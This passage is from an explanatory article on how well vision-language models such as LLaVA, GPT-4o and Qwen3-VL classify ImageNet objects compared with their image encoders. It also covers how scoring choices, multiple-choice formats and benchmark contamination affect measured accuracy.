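- Further training of the projector alone, with the encoder and the language model frozen, brought LLaVA to 85.7%.
- LLaVA's accuracy was 82.7% on classes that its training data mentions more than 10,000 times and 3.0% on classes mentioned fewer than ten times. CLIP's own accuracy showed no such dependence.

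These results are good evidence that LLaVA had the features it needed but had rarely been trained to connect them to the right words. On three smaller datasets, training on captions that mentioned the class worked nearly as well as training on direct questions about it, so the training didn't have to look like classification.

Poor naming also hurts a model's answers to other questions about an object. The team wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about ImageNet objects, such as where an animal comes from, without naming the object. They included only questions that GPT-4 could answer when given the name, but it got just 61.2% from the picture. LLaVA got about 38% from the picture and 55.9% from the name, so much of its error came from gaps in the language model's knowledge. Training on ImageNet labels along with LLaVA's original data raised its score by 11.8 points.

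### Later tests of the finding

The 2024 comparison counted an answer as correct only if it contained the official class name. Kisel and colleagues showed that such scoring choices affect measured accuracy. GPT-4o gave an answer outside the supplied list for 5.3% of images, and the open models Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision did so for 10.5% and 26.8%. Mapping each of these answers to the nearest class name raised accuracy by 1.0, 2.9 and 9.3 percentage points, respectively.

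Multiple-choice tests err in the other direction. These are GPT-4o's scores on 625 photographs, one per class, judged by ImageNet's original labels:

| Names offered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The right one and three random ones | 99.6% |
| The right one and three that a classifier often confuses with it | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 | 74.7% |

This probably explains why some studies found that newer models had caught up with CLIP and others found them far behind. After stray answers were mapped to classes and labels were corrected, GPT-4o scored 82.4% on 625 classes, Qwen3-VL scored 76.7%, and the best SigLIP 2 model scored 87.1%.

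At least one newer open model still scores far below the encoder inside it. PaliGemma 2, which uses a SigLIP encoder, scored 47.9% on the corrected labels, while a SigLIP model of the same design scored 86.5% on its own. The comparison puts PaliGemma 2 at a disadvantage, because the class names wouldn't fit in its prompt and it had to answer without a list. But the missing list alone can't explain a gap of almost 39 points, given that Qwen3-VL did better without a list than with one.

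A language model may even help with image classification. *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification* (2025) reports that connecting a language model to a trained vision model and adding a reflection step improved ImageNet accuracy, and claims to be the first to show this.

An encoder's own scores may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work inside a larger model. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that a simple measure of how well an encoder's features line up with text predicts the larger model's performance much better than earlier methods. Many developers still rely on image-only measures, such as a linear probe.

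Jia and colleagues tested vision-language models on questions that GPT-4o wrote and answered about the hard photographs in ImageNet-A. The models lost accuracy on these and on the study's altered pictures, though those with SigLIP encoders were comparatively stable. GPT-4o's own mistakes would count as correct answers, so the questions need a human check before anyone relies on the exact scores.

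### Which failures have gone

The best models no longer have serious trouble naming common objects, as they did in early 2024. Drawings and other renditions have also mostly stopped being a special problem. In the 2026 relabelling study by Volkov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 did nearly as well on them as on other pictures.

In 2023, open models usually scored below chance on paired questions. By 2025 the best model got all four answers right in 55% of NaturalBench's groups, up from 26% for GPT-4V but well below the 92% for people. Direction and comparison were among the hardest skills in the 2024 results, and in 2026 GPT-5.4 was still poor at judging how far an object had turned.

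The 55% score dates from 2025, and earlier scores rose quickly, so models released since then may score higher. Researchers were still using both benchmarks in 2026. For example, *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) reports results on MMVP and all four NaturalBench scores.

A high score from a new model would be hard to interpret, because the questions have been public since 2024 and may be in its training data. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on half of NaturalBench raised its score on the other half by about 10 points, so training on similar questions helps even without exact copies. The procedure takes little enough work that someone could repeat it on photographs taken after a model's training data was collected, using a current contrastive model instead of the old CLIP to pick the pairs.
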